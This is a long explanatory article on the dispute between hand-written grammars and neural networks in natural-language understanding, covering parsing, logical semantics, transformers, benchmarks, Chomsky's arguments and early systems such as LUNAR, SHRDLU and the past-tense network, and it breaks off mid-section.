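# Grammars and neural networks in natural-language understanding: the dispute and the attempts to combine them

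## Grammars, logical forms and learned vectors

Natural-language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence that tries to work out what a text means, for example to answer a question about it or infer what follows from it. Since the 1950s, researchers have taken two approaches. Some write down the rules of a language and have the machine apply them to symbols. Others have the machine learn patterns from large amounts of text, nowadays with a neural network, which is a large web of simple arithmetic units whose settings are adjusted during training. Neuro-symbolic systems try to use both approaches.

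Learning from text is currently the dominant approach. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, devotes the first of its three volumes to language models, leaves grammars to the third, and puts logical representations of meaning in an online appendix. In early systems, finding a sentence's grammatical structure was a crucial step towards finding its meaning. Jurafsky and Martin now see it as useful mainly for studying what happens inside language models and for research on language and society. Much of the dispute is about whether grammars deserve this demotion. Following it requires some knowledge of how both approaches work, which the sentence "The dog chased the cat" is enough to illustrate.

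### Rules and formulas

A formal grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that determines which sentences belong to a language and how each one breaks down into parts. The most familiar kind is the context-free grammar. This one covers the example:

```
S   → NP VP
NP  → Det N
VP  → V NP
Det → the
N   → dog | cat
V   → chased
```

Each arrow means that the symbol on the left may turn into whatever stands on the right, and the bar separates alternatives. S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, Det for determiner, N for noun and V for verb. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol whatever the neighbouring symbols are. Formally, as Jurafsky and Martin define it, such a grammar has four components: a set of abstract symbols (S, NP and so on), a separate set of words, the rules, each with a single abstract symbol on its left, and a start symbol, here S. The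 language of the grammar is every string of words that the rules can reach from the start symbol. Nine steps reach the example:

```
S ⇒ NP VP
  ⇒ Det N VP
  ⇒ the N VP
  ⇒ the dog VP
  ⇒ the dog V NP
  ⇒ the dog chased NP
  ⇒ the dog chased Det N
  ⇒ the dog chased the N
  ⇒ the dog chased the cat
```

A parse tree records the same steps as a diagram of how the words group into phrases:

```
             S
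         /       \
       NP          VP
      /  \        /   \
    Det   N      V     NP
     |    |      |    /  \
    the  dog  chased Det  N
                      |   |
                     the  cat
```

This grammar allows exactly four sentences, one of which is "The cat chased the cat". A few more rules would let a noun phrase or a verb phrase take a prepositional phrase such as "with the bell". Since a prepositional phrase contains a noun phrase, which could take another prepositional phrase, the number of sentences would become infinite. The new rules would also create ambiguity. "The dog chased the cat with the bell" would have two trees, one in which "with the bell" describes the cat and one in which it describes the chasing, and the rules wouldn't favour either. Jurafsky and Martin call ambiguity the most serious problem for parsers, the programs that find these trees.

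A tree shows grouping and leaves the meaning open. For that, semanticists use a logical form, a formula in a language with exact rules that states what the sentence means. Here it is chased(dog, cat), where the first position is for the chaser and the second for whatever it chases. To build it, each word gets a meaning and each grammar rule gets an instruction for combining meanings. "Dog" and "cat" contribute the individuals dog and cat. "The" passes the noun's meaning up unchanged, which is a simplification: it pretends that the world contains one dog and one cat. "Chased" contributes a function with two empty slots, λy.λx.chased(x, y), where each λ marks a slot and the slot for y fills first. The rest is substitution:

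```
the cat                 cat
chased the cat          (λy.λx.chased(x, y))(cat)  =  λx.chased(x, cat)
the dog                 dog
The dog chased the cat  (λx.chased(x, cat))(dog)   =  chased(dog, cat)
```

The middle stage, λx.chased(x, cat), is the meaning of the verb phrase, the property of having chased the cat. At every node of the tree, the meaning of the phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine, a principle semanticists call compositionality. This lets the same entries produce chased(cat, dog) for "The cat chased the dog". Formulas also support inference. "Every dog chased the cat" becomes ∀x(dog(x) → chased(x, cat)), or "for every x, if x is a dog, then x chased the cat". Given this formula and the fact that Rex is a dog, a theorem prover will derive that Rex chased the cat, without any earlier text about Rex.

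Semantic parsing means translating sentences into logical forms or programs. Grammars can differ in how much information they put in rules and how much they attach to individual words. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) puts most of it in the words' categories.

### The same sentence as vectors

A neural network for language has no S, no NP and no λ in it. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. With three invented numbers per word, the example might look like this:

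```
the     ( 0.1, -0.4,  0.0)
dog     ( 0.9,  0.3, -0.7)
chased  (-0.2,  1.1,  0.5)
the     ( 0.1, -0.4,  0.0)
cat     ( 0.8,  0.4, -0.6)
```

Real vectors are far longer, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single number in them. The values come from training the network to predict words. Suppose the network receives "The dog chased the" and gives "cat" a probability of 0.10 as the next word. If the text continues with "cat", the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 2.30. Training then slightly adjusts the word vectors and the network's internal settings, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the network later gives "cat" a probability of 0.20 in the same context, the error falls to about 1.61. "Dog" and "cat" appear in similar contexts, so many such corrections leave them with similar vectors, as in the table. Linguists proposed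 in the 1950s that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis.

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It can calculate the probability of the whole example one word at a time, multiplying the probability of "the" by that of "dog" after "the", that of "chased" after "the dog", and so on. A program can generate text from these predictions by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text so far. It can also produce answers this way, because in ordinary text an answer is a likely continuation of a question, and developers strengthen this tendency with further training on instructions and replies. The simplest language models count how often short runs of words occur. Today's large ones are neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin report that one of these, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion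 weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Averaging the word vectors of "The dog chased the cat" gives the same result as averaging those of "The cat chased the dog", so the average does not show who chased whom. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) counts this loss of structure among the main limits of the older vector models. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, addresses it by adding information about each token's position and by using an operation called attention to recompute each token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from the tokens up to that point. For every token, the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "cat" in the first sentence, it compares the query of "cat" with the key of each token so far by multiplying the two lists number by number and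 adding up the products. It rescales these scores and converts them into positive weights that sum to one, then uses the values, mixed in those proportions, to compute the new vector for "cat". If "chased" receives a large weight, the new vector can reflect that the cat was chased. Jurafsky and Martin describe the original transformer as using vectors of 512 numbers and eight such attention operations, or heads, side by side; current models stack from 12 to 96 or more layers of them. The resulting vectors may contain an equivalent of chased(dog, cat), although nobody wrote it in by hand.

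### Why combine them, and how

Rules are exact and people can read them. If the toy grammar swapped chaser and chased, someone could find the faulty line, correct it, and know that every sentence using it was now right. But writing rules takes a lot of work. In the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences with parse trees that linguists corrected by hand, verb phrases alone expand in about 4,500 different ways, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Rules are also brittle, and the toy grammar yields no tree at all for "The dog chased teh cat". A language model can usually handle the typing error, and it learned its coverage of English from text without anyone listing the constructions. It has no line to inspect, however, so its good record on who-chased-whom sentences is evidence that it will read the next one correctly, but doesn't guarantee it.

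There is a similar split over meaning. According to Millière, formal semantics deals well with quantifiers like "every", negation and inference, but poorly with the content of ordinary words. The formula chased(dog, cat), for example, doesn't specify what chasing is. Word vectors place "chase" near "pursue" but have trouble with "every" and "not". How much a combination can add depends in part on how far current language models have overcome that trouble, which is an empirical question. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025) write in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* that the hope is that combined systems will need less data, generalize better and be able to explain their answers.

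The label "neuro-symbolic" is now used broadly, and Belle and Marcus speak of a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. A stricter definition is more useful here, in which a system is neuro-symbolic if a neural network and explicit symbols with defined meanings both take part in learning or in producing the answer. Mättas, Järv and Tammet use nearly the same definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* and specify what it excludes. A language model does not qualify for the sole reason that it looks up documents, calls a tool or writes out its reasoning in English. It qualifies if it writes something like a query or a proof that a separate program then runs or checks by fixed rules.

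Grammars and logic can meet neural networks in four arrangements.

The loosest way to combine the two is to use symbols as extra input or as a training signal. A network might receive the parse tree of "The dog chased the cat" along with the words, or training might add a penalty whenever an output breaks a stated rule. The network remains an ordinary network, and it can still break the rule after training with the penalty.

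Some models integrate grammar more tightly by building it into the network's computation. The network can compute a vector for "the cat", combine it with the vector for "chased" to get one for the verb phrase, and continue up the tree until it has a vector for the sentence. Alternatively, a language model can generate the tree together with the words. In both cases the tree affects every prediction, so errors in the tree also harm the predictions.

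In the hand-off arrangement, the network translates the sentence into chased(dog, cat), and a symbolic engine, such as a theorem prover or database, answers questions from the formula. Sinha and colleagues describe LEFT, in which a language model turns a question about an image into a logical program and a separate executor runs it. They also describe DeepProbLog, which lets the error signal travel back through the logic. For example, networks read two handwritten digits, a logic program adds them, and the networks can learn to recognise digits from the correct sums alone. The weak point of a hand-off is the translation, because if the network writes chased(cat, dog), the engine will reason correctly but from the wrong formula.

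Finally, researchers may find symbolic structure in a trained network even though no one put it there. Jurafsky and Martin cite work that found attention heads linking a direct object to its verb, as "cat" would be linked to "chased" in "the dog chased the cat". Such a network is not neuro-symbolic by the definition above, but it matters to the dispute because if training on plain text already produces the structure, the case for adding it by hand is weaker.

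Such classifications usually refer to a taxonomy that the computer scientist Henry Kautz published in 2022, whose six patterns Mättas and colleagues set out. "Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro" corresponds to symbols as a training signal, since rules enter through training. Two patterns come close to a built-in grammar. In "Neuro_{Symbolic}", a fixed symbolic scheme constrains the network's predictions, and in "Neuro[Symbolic]", the network's own architecture contains explicit reasoning steps. The hand-off corresponds to "Neuro|Symbolic", or to "Symbolic[Neuro]" when the symbolic program calls the network as a subroutine. The remaining pattern, "Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic", requires only symbolic input and output. Machine translation by a plain neural network and every chatbot meet this requirement, so fitting the pattern is little indication of whether a system uses rules. The taxonomy classifies designs,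 so it does not cover structure discovered after training.

### Measuring understanding

Claims that a combination "improves understanding" rest on a handful of measures, and they test different things.

Researchers measure parsing accuracy by comparing a system's tree with one that human annotators approved. A phrase counts as correct if it starts and ends at the right words and has the right label. Not counting the labels of single words, the example's tree has four phrases: the sentence, two noun phrases and the verb phrase. A parser that missed the verb phrase and got the others right would have a precision of 3/3, since everything it proposed was correct, and a recall of 3/4. The usual summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.86. It measures agreement with the annotators' grammar, which is not the same as understanding the sentence.

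Exact match is stricter and closer to meaning. A predicted logical form is counted as correct only if it is identical to the reference. If the reference is chased(dog, cat), the prediction chased(cat, dog) is rightly marked wrong, even though it contains all the right symbols. But a correct formula can also be marked wrong if it lists two conditions in a different order, so many evaluations instead run the formula and compare the answers.

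In an entailment test, a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog chased the cat" entails that the dog chased an animal, but not that the dog caught the cat. In a question-answering test, the system answers questions such as "What did the dog chase?" Both tests can use any text and need no agreed grammar, but systems can use shortcuts on both. A system that has learned only that dogs tend to chase cats will answer the question correctly. "The cat chased the dog" is a better test, because the likely guess, that the dog chased the cat, is wrong.

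Minimal-pair tests measure grammar alone. The tester takes two nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs chase the cat" and "The dogs chases the cat", and checks whether a language model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The test compares sentences because a low probability on its own may only mean that a sentence is long or its words are rare. Guessing would score 50%. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known collection, uses templates to generate 1,000 pairs for each of 67 contrasts in 12 areas of English grammar. Some contrasts are simple, such as subject-verb agreement. Others are subtler. "The truck has ever tipped over" is ungrammatical because "ever" needs something like a negation, while "The truck has clearly tipped over" is fine. A model that counted runs of five words scored 61.2%. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, scored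 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This argument addresses the complaint about plausibility better than the one about variety. Twenty people checked the labels on a sample of only five pairs from each set of 1,000. For a Romanian counterpart, *BLiMP-RO* (2026), 50 to 56 native speakers judged every item.

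Current models match people on this test, at least when asked directly which sentence is better. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked three models to judge 348 BLiMP pairs. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for a single human judge and 93.4% for a panel of five. Part of that success is agreement with the linguists who wrote the templates. For 19 of the pairs, no more than half of the human judges preferred the sentence labelled correct, and the models caught only 9% to 20% of such cases, compared with 47% for one person. Tang and Qu also had a model look for faulty pairs in English and Quebec French. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten smaller language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those it flagged than on those it passed. Deleting the flagged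 pairs would therefore raise the models' scores by removing sentences that people judge without trouble.

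## Hand-written grammars and the case against statistics, 1948 to 1985

The first models that predicted words came from research on telephones and telegraphs. The number of messages a line can carry depends partly on how predictable they are, so Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated English as the output of a random process in which the probability of each letter or word depends on the ones before it. He wrote that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem.

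In the simplest version that uses any context at all, only the preceding word matters. Researchers now call this a bigram model:

```
P(w1 w2 ... wn) = P(w1 | start) × P(w2 | w1) × ... × P(wn | wn-1) × P(end | wn)

P(b | a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs)
```

Suppose a collection of English contains only "the dog chased the cat", "the cat slept" and "the dog slept". All three sentences start with "the". "The" occurs four times, twice before "dog" and twice before "cat". "Dog" occurs twice, once before "chased". "Chased" occurs once, before "the", and "cat" ends a sentence on one of its two occurrences. Multiplying these proportions gives "the dog chased the cat" a probability of 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16. "The cat chased the dog" gets zero because "chased" never follows "cat" in the collection, a result that mattered a good deal in the later argument.

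Shannon built his samples by hand, without a computer. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, then read from another page until he met the same word and copied the one after it, repeating the process with each new word. Words drawn independently, at their ordinary frequencies, produced "REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT". When each word depended on the one before it, the result was "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He noted that such samples read reasonably well over about twice the span that the model takes into account, and concluded that a complex enough process of this kind could represent a source of text satisfactorily. Taking more preceding words into account by hand would have required enormous labour. There would also have been too little text to estimate the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model that uses the two preceding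 words has 10^15 probabilities to estimate, and nearly all of those word triples will be missing from any collection of text.

### If, then, either, or

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no amount of counting would turn such a model into a grammar of English. His first argument covers the much wider class of finite-state devices, which have a fixed number of internal states and produce a word each time they move from one to another. These include bigram models, whose state is the last word, and models that look back any fixed number of words.

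There are very simple languages that no finite-state device can produce. One consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always with as many b's as a's. Mathematicians write it a^n b^n. Suppose that a device with k states did produce all of these strings and no others. For each n from 1 to k + 1, pick one route by which it produces a^n b^n, and note which state it is in after the last a. That makes k + 1 notes but only k possible states, so two different numbers, i and j, must share a state. From that state the device can finish with i b's, since that is how it completes one of the two strings. But it can also get there after j a's. It can therefore produce j a's followed by i b's, which isn't in the language, and the supposition fails. A context-free grammar needs only two rules:

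```
Z → ab
Z → aZb

Z ⇒ aZb ⇒ aaZbb ⇒ aaabbb
```

Each use of the second rule adds an a and its matching b together, so there is nothing to count.

Chomsky claimed that English contains nested pairs of words. "If" pairs with a later "then", and "either" with a later "or", and a whole sentence can stand between the two words. That sentence may contain another such pair, as in "If either the dog barks or the cat runs, then the door opens". The rules of English set no limit on this nesting, so no grammar with a fixed number of states can handle every case.

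The conclusion is widely accepted, but the proof had a gap. Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, points out that "if" often appears without "then", and "either" without "or", so these words don't have to pair up like the a's and b's in a^n b^n. He also notes that a finite-state language can contain a part that is not finite-state. For example, the set of all strings of a's and b's is finite-state, but it contains a^n b^n. A valid proof therefore has to isolate the non-finite-state part of English with an operation that preserves finite-stateness.

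Relative clauses allow this. "The cat died" can become "The cat the dog chased died" and then "The cat the dog the rat bit chased died". Each sentence has some number of phrases like "the cat", then some number of verbs like "chased", then "died". The set of all strings with this pattern is finite-state, and the overlap of two finite-state languages is always finite-state, so if English were finite-state, the grammatical strings with this pattern would be too. But the grammatical strings are the ones with exactly one more noun than verbs like "chased", and the counting argument shows that such a set is not finite-state.

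Even the repaired proof assumes that English allows such nesting to any depth, although most people can't follow the sentence about the rat. Chomsky anticipated this objection. He granted that a limit on sentence length would make a finite-state grammar possible in principle, since it could list every sentence, but he argued that it would be too complicated to be useful or interesting. For real, finite speakers, then, the argument shows that a grammar with nested phrases describes their language far more simply, but not that a finite-state model must predict ordinary text badly.

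Chomsky did not think context-free rules were sufficient either. He wanted them to generate only a core of simple sentences, and further rules, called transformations, to derive the rest from that core. A transformation turns one tree into another, for example the tree for "The dog chased the cat" into the tree for "The cat was chased by the dog".

### Colorless green ideas

The second argument is against probability itself. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, but English speakers recognise it as a grammatical sentence and read it with normal intonation. They read "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" like a list. Presumably nobody in 1956 had seen or heard any two neighbouring words from either string together. In a 1957 book, Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would rule out both strings as equally remote from English. If a model can't distinguish the two strings,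 grammaticality must be something other than high probability.

The toy bigram model above does give both strings zero probability, and it gives "the cat chased the dog" zero as well. But Pereira (2000) observed in *Formal grammar and information theory* that the argument depends on the unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it hasn't seen. That is true only of models that use raw counts. Smoothing methods, which reserve some probability for unseen events, already existed when Chomsky wrote. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had devised one, which Good published in 1953.

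Pereira tested the example with a bigram model that passes through a hidden class c on the way from one word to the next:

```
P(next word | word) = sum over c of  P(c | word) × P(next word | c)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" leads to a certain class half the time, and that one word in a thousand from that class is "ideas". Then "green ideas" gets a probability of at least 0.0005 even if the pair has never occurred, because "green" resembles other words that came before words like "ideas". Pereira allowed 16 classes, which the training procedure worked out from newspaper text without being given categories such as noun or adjective. For 100,000 words, such a model has about 3.2 million probabilities, while a full table of word pairs has 10 billion. Pereira's model gave Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversal.

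Pereira's result refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. It does not answer the first argument, because his model is itself a finite-state device and would fail on a^n b^n. It also does not show that grammaticality is a kind of probability. The figure compares two strings made of the same five words, and there is no probability above which strings in general are grammatical.

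This one pair doesn't show how well word probabilities track people's judgements in general. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, got a ratio of only about 38 from a model based on runs of three words. They also had people compare all 120 orders of the five words, two at a time. People rated three orders above Chomsky's own, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". The three-word model and a small neural network, both trained on 100 million words, accounted for 10% to 20% of the variation in these ratings. Both models were weak by present standards, so the result is better evidence about word counts than about the statistical approach as a whole.

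Hardly anyone made Pereira's objection at the time. Pullum writes that after Chomsky's attack, work on statistical approaches to grammar virtually disappeared for thirty years. Engineers returned to word counts sooner, and Perrine (2023), in *Inaccessible Neural Language Models Could Reinvigorate Linguistic Nativism*, dates the revival to speech recognition in the 1970s. Chomsky kept his view and made a related argument against ChatGPT in 2023.

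### Questions about moon rocks

Meanwhile, people who wanted computers to understand English wrote rules. One of the most thorough attempts began in the summer of 1970, when NASA officials approached William Woods, a young computer scientist, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Solving the Problem of Meaning*. Geologists' analyses of the rocks from the first moon landing were in a database that only people who knew its conventions could use. Aluminum was listed as AL2O3, for instance, and high-alkali rocks as TYPEAS. Woods and his colleagues built LUNAR, which let geologists type their questions in English.

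*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes a question-answering system with three components. A parser with a dictionary of about 3,500 words found the structure of the question. A set of hand-written rules turned that structure into a small program. A third component ran the program on the database, whose main table had 13,000 entries.

The parser used an augmented transition network, which resembles a finite-state device except that one network can call another. Each network is a set of states joined by arcs. A word arc uses up one word of the input, and a jump arc uses up none. A push arc suspends the current network, runs another to find a whole phrase, and then returns to the same place. In the question "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?", the sentence network gets through "what is" on word arcs and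 then pushes for a noun phrase. The noun-phrase network reads "the average concentration" and pushes for a prepositional phrase. The prepositional-phrase network reads "of" and pushes for another noun phrase, so the noun-phrase network starts a second time before its first run has ended. Because calls can nest without limit, the parser can handle the patterns that a finite-state device cannot. The network is called "augmented" because its arcs can also test conditions and store pieces of the sentence under names such as "subject". This lets the parser put a passive sentence back into active order and produce trees much like the underlying ones that Chomsky's 1965 theory assigned to sentences.

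Next, the semantic rules matched patterns in the tree. Simplified, the program for the aluminum question would be:

```
for every sample x in class TYPEAS:
    look up the AL2O3 measurement of x
average the measurements and print the result
```

Woods held that the meaning of an expression is the procedure for finding out whether it is true or what it refers to, an idea he called procedural semantics. The procedures didn't depend on how any particular database was laid out. He first developed the method for questions about airline flights, then applied it to questions about his own grammar, such as how many arcs leave a given state.

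In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR understood and answered 78% of the questions correctly. Clerical mistakes such as wrong dictionary entries caused 12% to fail, and real problems with parsing or interpretation caused the other 10%. (The 90% figure sometimes quoted counts the clerical failures as successes.) This was an impressive result for its time because the questioners had no instructions about phrasing. But their questions all had to be about things in the database, and comparatives were excluded because LUNAR couldn't yet handle them. Woods adds that the system was never tested in real operational use. The researchers also avoided questions that called for judgement. The project's final report, quoted in Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, gives "Does the moon have a hot core?" as a question they were not interested in.

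### A command in the blocks world

LUNAR could only look things up, while SHRDLU could also act, though only within a simulation. Terry Winograd presented SHRDLU in his MIT thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). A screen showed a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a robot arm that could move them.

The best-known conversation with SHRDLU starts with the command "Pick up a big red block". The parser, whose grammar rules were themselves small programs, classified the words as an imperative clause with the verb "pick up" and the noun phrase "a big red block" as its object. Winograd didn't wait for a complete tree before bringing in meaning. As soon as the parser had a noun phrase, a semantic routine translated it into a description to check against the scene:

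```
find x such that:  block(x),  red(x),  big(x)
then do:           pickup(x)
```

Because the phrase began with "a", any match would do. Later in the same conversation the user asked for "the pyramid" when there were several, and SHRDLU replied that it didn't understand which one was meant. Here the search found a block, call it B, with a green block G on top of it. The planner had a routine for each kind of goal, and each routine could set further goals:

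```
pick up B
    grasp B
        clear the top of B
            get rid of G
                find a free space
                put G there
        move the hand to B and close it
    raise the hand
```

After carrying out these steps, SHRDLU printed "OK". It also recorded which goal had led to which, so it could later explain why it had moved a block. These explanations were accurate accounts of what the program had done, which a language model's account of its own reasoning may not be. All of this depended on a complete and correct description of SHRDLU's world, including the position of every block.

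### Montague's exact semantics for English

Woods and Winograd wrote their meaning rules to suit a task. In a few papers of the early 1970s, the logician Richard Montague claimed much more generally that there is no important theoretical difference between English and the formal languages of logic. If he was right, it should be possible to write a grammar of English in which each rule has an exact instruction for computing meaning. He wrote such a grammar for a small fragment of the language.

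Phrases such as "every dog" were an obvious difficulty. In "The dog chased the cat", "the dog" can be treated as the name of an individual, but there is no individual called every dog. Montague's solution was to let a noun phrase stand for a function that takes a property and gives back true or false. "Every dog" is true of a property if every dog has it. "A cat" is true of a property if at least one cat has it. With P for the property, ∃y for "there is a y such that" and ∧ for "and", "Every dog chased a cat" comes out like this:

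```
every dog               λP.∀x(dog(x) → P(x))
a cat                   λP.∃y(cat(y) ∧ P(y))
chased a cat            λx.∃y(cat(y) ∧ chased(x, y))
every dog chased a cat  ∀x(dog(x) → ∃y(cat(y) ∧ chased(x, y)))
```

Putting the property in the third line into the slot P of the first gives the last line. It states that for every dog there is some cat that it chased, possibly a different cat for each dog. But the English sentence can also mean that every dog chased the same cat. Montague derived this reading by first building "every dog chased it" and then replacing the pronoun with "a cat", which gives ∃y(cat(y) ∧ ∀x(dog(x) → chased(x, y))). If Rex chased Tom and Fido chased Felix, and there are no other animals and no other chases, the formula in the last line is true and this one is false. The sentence is ambiguous, but each way of building it has exactly one meaning, so the grammar is still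 compositional.

Montague had shown that "every" and "a", which look unlike their counterparts in logic, could have precise and uniform meanings. Question-answering systems need such meanings too, and quantifiers like these are the main topic of Woods's 1978 account. But Montague's theory was not a program, and it offered no procedure for choosing the right analysis of a sentence from the possible ones.

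### Why the rules did not scale

Machine translation, the largest attempt to apply rules to open text, had run into trouble before LUNAR or SHRDLU existed. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules, and its developers talked of solving the problem within a few years. The US government paid for a decade of further work. In 1966 a government committee set up to judge the results, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. US funding fell sharply. The committee had no statistical system to compare with, so its report is evidence against the translation programs of the time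 but not for any alternative. It also recommended more research on computational linguistics.

LUNAR and SHRDLU did much better by staying within small worlds, but they were hard to extend. Each new word needed a dictionary entry with its grammatical properties and a rule for its meaning. Clerical errors caused 12% of LUNAR's questions to fail, which suggests that even 3,500 entries were hard to keep in order. Millière notes that such systems also adapted poorly to new subjects, because each subject needed new rules about the things in it. James Lighthill counted SHRDLU among the few hopeful signs in his bleak 1973 review of artificial intelligence for the British government, but Winograd soon abandoned it for a system built on different principles.

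Few people measured how far short these systems fell, so it is hard to be precise. Tennant complained in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* that the evaluations were unsystematic and incomplete, which had left the field unsure what it had achieved. LUNAR's figures are among the better ones, though they come from a single demonstration.

Better coverage would also have made ambiguity worse, because every rule that lets a grammar accept more sentences is liable to add unwanted parse trees to sentences it already accepted. Ambiguity also grows quickly as phrases are added. "The dog chased the cat with the bell" has two parse trees, and adding "in the garden" raises the number to five. A third such phrase makes it fourteen and a fourth forty-two. SHRDLU could often choose between trees by checking its scene of blocks. Told to put the blue pyramid on the block in the box, it could check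 whether there was a blue pyramid on a block, or a block in the box. A program that reads newspapers has no such scene to check. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that translation, too, requires knowledge from outside the text. His example was "The box was in the pen", where readers can tell that the pen is an enclosure for a child only because they know the usual sizes of boxes and pens.

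People rarely notice these alternatives because most are implausible. A grammar of the kind Chomsky defined can't rank its forty-two trees by plausibility unless someone writes more rules to do so. Shannon's models ranked what they produced but had no trees. From the late 1980s, researchers attached probabilities to grammar rules to get both trees and rankings.

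## Neural networks and the argument from systematicity, 1986 to 1995

While some researchers attached probabilities to grammar rules, others tried to do without rules. They went back to neural networks, which had first attracted interest in the 1950s and early 1960s, and called their approach connectionism. Their most discussed early result on language came from a network with a very small task, which was to produce the sound of an English verb's past tense from the sound of the verb. The argument over that network soon grew into a broader dispute about whether any neural network could explain how people understand sentences.

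### A network for the past tense

Children learning English tend to go through three stages with past tenses. At first they use only a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and get them right ("went", "came"). Then they start to say "goed" or "wented", and they add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard before. Jean Berko found in 1958 that children who learned "rick" as the name of an action would often use "ricked" as its past tense. Finally they return to "went" but still add "-ed" to new verbs. Most researchers took the middle stage as evidence that children had discovered a rule and were applying it too widely.

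In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that passes through similar stages in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, each either on or off. Every input unit is connected to every output unit, which makes about 212,000 weighted connections. The weights start at zero.

The input to such a network is a set of active units, and a set has no order. If each unit stood for one sound, "pit" and "tip" would look identical. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With # for the edge of a word, two examples are:

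```
kill     #ki  kil  il#
killed   #ki  kil  ild  ld#
```

Rumelhart and McClelland counted about 35 distinct sounds in English, which would make more than 42,000 triples, too many for the computers of the time. Triples are also so specific that learning about one would not help with similar ones. In the network, each triple instead switches on 16 units that stand for broader patterns. One of these units responds to any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth, as in "came" and many other words. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on many neighbouring units so that what the network learned about one verb would spread to verbs that sound like it.

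Each output unit adds up the weights from the active input units. The further this sum lies above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to switch on:

```
P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(sum - threshold) / T))
```

T controls how random the choice is. During training, the program compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the weights from all active input units rise by 1 and the threshold falls by 1. If it is on and should be off, those weights fall by 1 and the threshold rises by 1. If the unit is already correct, its weights and threshold stay the same.

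Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight units to show why this procedure produces errors like "goed". Each input switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular pattern is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays unchanged. Trained on only these two examples, the network learned both about equally well. When it was then trained on all 18 possible inputs, 17 of them pushed the weights towards swapping, and the network began to swap 7 with 8 in the exception too. It built up enough weight from units 1 and 4 to get the exception right again only once it was making very few mistakes on the regular inputs.

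The full network did much the same with verbs. It first saw ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each. Then 410 less common verbs were added, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 another 190 times. Its performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as the new verbs were added. For about twenty rounds, forms like "gived" were stronger in its output than forms like "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the verbs it had practised.

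Rumelhart and McClelland also tested their model on 86 verbs it had never seen. More than 90% of its output features were correct, and it had picked up some of the minor patterns of English. For "cling" it produced both "clinged" and "clung", and for "weep" both "weeped" and "wept". They concluded that a mechanism can behave as if it followed a rule without containing the rule. They compared this to a honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

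### "Membled" and "toureder"

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince examined Rumelhart and McClelland's model in detail and concluded that it had not learned the English past tense. It produced "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "squawked" for "squat". It added the past-tense ending twice to several verbs, as in "typeded", and gave no clear answer for "jump" or "pump". Pinker and Prince counted failures on 24 of the 72 new regular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had judged the same output more leniently, because the correct form was also among the network's strong answers for 12 of those 24. Even by their count, the network gave no strong correct answer for the other 12, which any adult speaker would get right.

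Some of the trouble came from the triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which break down as follows:

```
albal      #al  alb  lba  bal                 al#
albalbal   #al  alb  lba  bal  alb  lba  bal  al#
```

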